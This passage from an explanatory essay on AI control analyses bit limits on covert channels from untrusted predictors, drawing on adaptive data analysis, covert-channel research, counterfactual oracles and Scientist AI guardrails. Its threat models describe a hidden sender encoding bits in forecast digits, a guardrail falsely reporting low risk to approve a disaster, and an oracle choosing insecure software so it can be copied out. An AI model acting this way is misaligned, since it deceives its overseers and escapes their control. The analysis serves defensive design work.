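The factor 2^b also appears in a statistics problem that involves no sender. Analysts often reuse one dataset and choose later tests based on earlier results. A test they had fixed in advance might have only a small chance β of misleading them by luck. But the earlier results come from the same data, so they can lead the analysts to a test that happens to give a misleading result on that dataset.

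Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit this risk by counting bits. If the earlier results fit in k bits, the analysts can have seen at most 2^k different sets of results, which can have led them to at most 2^k different tests. Each test misleads with probability at most β, so the one they choose misleads with probability at most 2^k × β. With 10 bits of results and a β of 10⁻⁹, that is again about one in a million. The proof doesn't depend on how the results were produced, so it holds even if a program chose them to mislead the analysts.

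SparseValidate, one of the paper's methods, produces long records that take few bits to describe, as the Ladder rule does for leaderboards. Suppose an analyst asks 1,000 yes/no questions about whether a finding holds up, and the system stops after three failures. The exchange has about 167 million possible records, so 27.3 bits are enough to describe it, compared with 1,000 bits if any sequence of replies could occur. A filter that shuts a predictor down after its third abstention would similarly limit how much information its abstentions can convey.

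### Why an average number of bits is not enough

The selection bound requires a firm cap on the number of possible answers. Dwork and colleagues warn that a limit on mutual information, which is an average, gives much weaker protection. If an event has probability δ when the answer is unrelated to the data, an answer with k bits of mutual information can raise that probability to as much as

k / (2 log₂(1/δ)).

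For k = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this is about 17%, compared with one in a million under a firm cap of 10 bits. As in Smith's comparison of two programs, the average can be low even when rare leaks are large. A channel that sends 30 bits one time in six, and nothing otherwise, averages only 5 bits, but 30 bits are enough to pick out a one-in-a-billion event.

Noise creates the same gap. In the advertising design by Tiwari and colleagues, randomised response cuts the capacity of four labels from 11.97 bits to 5.3, but a hostile model can still achieve a selection factor far above the 39 (2^5.3) that this capacity might suggest. Suppose one of the 4,000 label combinations causes some harm. A random choice produces it once in 4,000 releases, while a hostile model that aims for it succeeds 26% of the time despite the noise. That is about 1,030 times as often, which corresponds to 10 bits.

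Dwork and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, max-information, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output can raise the probability of any dataset. Designers who want to rule out rare disasters should use a worst-case measure like this one, and use capacity only to estimate how fast a long message could get out.

### The small message criterion

Another weakness of capacity is that it describes long messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) falls towards zero and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 units. A channel that sends 100 bits at once and only noise after that also has zero capacity.

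Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a "small message criterion". Designers would state how many bits someone may leak, in how much time and with what fidelity, and tighten these limits for more sensitive secrets. They meant the criterion to supplement capacity, because they thought practical secure systems could never get rid of covert channels completely.

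The hospital could apply this to the fact that a patient takes a certain drug. Suppose the sender shifts a forecast up or down by 0.01 to reveal that one bit, and the filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A reader who sees one forecast guesses correctly 69% of the time. If the hospital publishes a forecast for the same patient every day with fresh noise, a reader who averages 30 of them is right 99.7% of the time. A rule that nobody may guess the fact with more than 75% accuracy would allow one forecast but not a month of daily forecasts, even though the capacity per answer is the same in both cases.

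The criterion also matters under the square-root law, because the sender in the earlier example could still hide 28 bits in 10,000 answers.

A message can be short when the reader already knows the context. US West needed only three digits to threaten McLeod because both companies knew which market each number referred to and what a retaliatory bid would cost. An accomplice who already has a complete plan for a break-in may need only one bit, signaling that the guards have left, to know when to start.

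Such a signal usually needs a few more bits to prevent false alarms. If the accomplice acts on any odd last digit, an honest predictor will set off the plan almost at once. At 100 forecasts a day, a given pattern of 20 odd and even last digits would turn up by chance about once in 29 years. The two sides could instead agree in advance on one question and use a single bit, but an honest answer would then start the plan half the time.

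### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A forecast can also change events through its plain meaning, without any hidden code. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if a trusted predictor publishes a forecast of 2%. If the predictor publishes 95% instead, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Either forecast would be correct once published. Choosing between them takes one bit, and that choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

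Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated a milder version with 26 fictional companies. When the oracle's forecast is public, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would prove correct.

They trained a "counterfactual oracle" on this problem. In a small share of cases, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it against what happens. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has no incentive to influence the people who read them. Its error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones, because it had learned to predict profits in a world where nobody hears the forecast. This design removes the oracle's motive for steering events, but publishing its forecast of 6 still raises the profit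 to 7.8.

Bengio and colleagues answer the problem by separating what the Scientist AI predicts from what it publishes. The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "how likely is this event if the system publishes the forecast q?" It treats publication as an outside intervention. Each of these questions has a single correct answer under the Bayesian posterior, even when several forecasts would come true. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that satisfies

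q = probability of the event if the system publishes q.

If several do, the rule of choosing the lowest predicted harm would select 2% for the bank.

Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more. The true chance is 20% if they avoid the road and 80% if they don't. The scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch, which in whole percentages is 50%, off by 30 points.

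The scaffold's choice still depends on the network's estimates. A sender could claim that the bank would have a 40% chance of failing if a 2% forecast were published. The scaffold would then reject 2% as inconsistent, and 95% might be the only candidate left. No outcome would expose the false estimate, because nobody would have published the 2% forecast. The guardrail should still withhold the 95% forecast because it would make failure more likely, so the sender would also have to corrupt the estimate the guardrail uses.

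### One false "safe"

A guardrail's decision to release or withhold something is one bit, whatever is at stake. Suppose another AI system proposes an action that would raise the chance of a disaster from 1% to 30%. The guardrail blocks any action that multiplies the odds of disaster by 1.65 or more. To get this one through, a sender inside the guardrail has to report a risk of about 1.6% instead of 30%.

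That is a huge error, but it may happen only once. It adds 0.08 to the expected Brier score on that question, but only 8 × 10⁻⁸ to the average over a million questions, about 450 times less than hiding 4.39 bits in every answer would add. The selection bound doesn't help either, because a guardrail that tossed a coin would approve the action half the time.

The argument by Bengio and colleagues that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't cover this case, because it applies to harms that need many such errors. One of their examples is a system that helps one person or company gain dangerous economic or political power, which would take a long series of plausible but misleading outputs. But when a laboratory asks a guardrail whether to release the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, one error is enough to cause harm.

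A bit limit isn't effective just because a harm requires many errors. Suppose a harm requires 10,000 particular yes/no answers. Random answers produce it with probability 2^−10,000, but a sender that controls all 10,000 answers has 2^10,000 sequences to choose from, so the selection bound is 1. The limit helps only if it stops the system before the system has given enough answers to cause the harm. A guardrail in daily use will soon give 10,000, so protection has to come from training that makes a sender unlikely, or from people noticing the damage before it is complete.

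### What one bit of choice is worth

Researchers sometimes measure an untrusted system's freedom in "bits of optimisation". *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a way to reduce the number of bits. People ask a powerful but untrustworthy oracle for any output that meets a stated standard, such as a valid design. Fischer assumes that only a tiny fraction of these outputs are dangerous, because an output must be highly optimised for some other goal to serve that goal well. The method bans most outputs at random, so that probably a few acceptable ones remain but no dangerous ones do.

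For example, suppose 2⁴⁰ outputs meet the standard and 2²⁰ of them are dangerous. If the random rule keeps one output in 2³⁵, about 32 acceptable outputs remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is about 1 in 33,000. The selection bound gives the same figure. The oracle has 5 bits of choice and a random acceptable output is dangerous with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the bound is 2⁵ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁵.

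In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern objected that unsafe plans are common, because security fails unless someone works hard at it. In Gwern's scenario, an oracle writing a plan to cure cancer has to choose between two reputable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. It picks MongoDB because users often leave its default passwords in place, and outsiders then get in and copy the oracle. This one binary choice causes the damage, even though every step of the plan looks reasonable.

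Another commenter replied that this was an important bit, not a random one. Under Fischer's method, one bit is a choice between two complete plans that survived the random ban, and the oracle can't decide how they differ. How much this limits the oracle depends on how common the flaw is. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, at least one of two random plans will use it 75% of the time, but if only 1% do, that falls to 2%. An oracle that can set the database freely can choose MongoDB every time. When only 1% of acceptable plans use it, this raises the chance from 1% to 100%, which takes at least 6.6 bits of selection even though the plan differs in only one place.

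Fischer agreed that measuring optimisation in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight". Fischer also thought people could prevent ordinary leaks like Gwern's by keeping the oracle's computer offline and running the plan on a different one. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. A third commenter doubted that dangerous outputs are rare for very ambitious goals, since the technology needed to achieve those goals could often be used to take over the world.

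By the selection bound, if a random yes/no answer would set off a catastrophe with probability q, a perfectly chosen one does so with probability at most 2q, so one bit of malicious choice can raise a one-in-a-billion risk to at most two in a billion. The bound holds even if small causes can have large and chaotic effects, which led someone else in the discussion to suggest that one bit might greatly raise the risk. Over 30 such answers, the maximum factor grows to about a billion.

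### Which threats a bit limit can contain

A limit in bits is most informative when the harm takes a lot of specific information that the reader lacks. The table assumes that the hospital's predictor makes 100 forecasts a day in whole percentages, and that a sender ignores accuracy and uses the forecasts' full capacity of 666 bits a day.

| Threat | Bits needed | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying out a one-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 33 million years |
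| Sending 5,000 letters of instructions | About 23,500 | 35 days |
| Leaking a 64-bit encryption key | 64 | 10 answers |
| Revealing whether a patient takes a drug | 1 | 1 answer |
| Choosing which of two self-fulfilling forecasts comes true | 1 | 1 answer |
| Approving one disastrous action | 1 | 1 answer |

The limit rules out the first threat and slows the second enough for an investigation. It protects the key only if the hospital replaces the key after fewer than ten answers. For the last three threats, sending fewer bits would mean giving no answer, so designers have to consider what each answer can set off. The hospital could let a forecast reserve a bed but require a doctor's decision before anyone cancels a treatment. It could also remove the patient's drug record from the query.

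The Scientist AI design limits the form of the answer and also counts risk. One threshold limits how much a single release may raise the odds of a specified harm, and a second limits the increase over the whole deployment. Both are necessary because small increases can multiply. If each of 500 releases raises the odds by 1%, together they can raise them 145-fold, turning a 1 in 10,000 chance into about 1.4%.

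Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. To keep the odds from more than doubling over 1,000 releases, each release could raise them by at most about 0.07%. They acknowledge that designers would first have to show how the increases combine in a real deployment. The budget also depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that understates the risk of one disastrous release can get it approved while using almost none of the budget.
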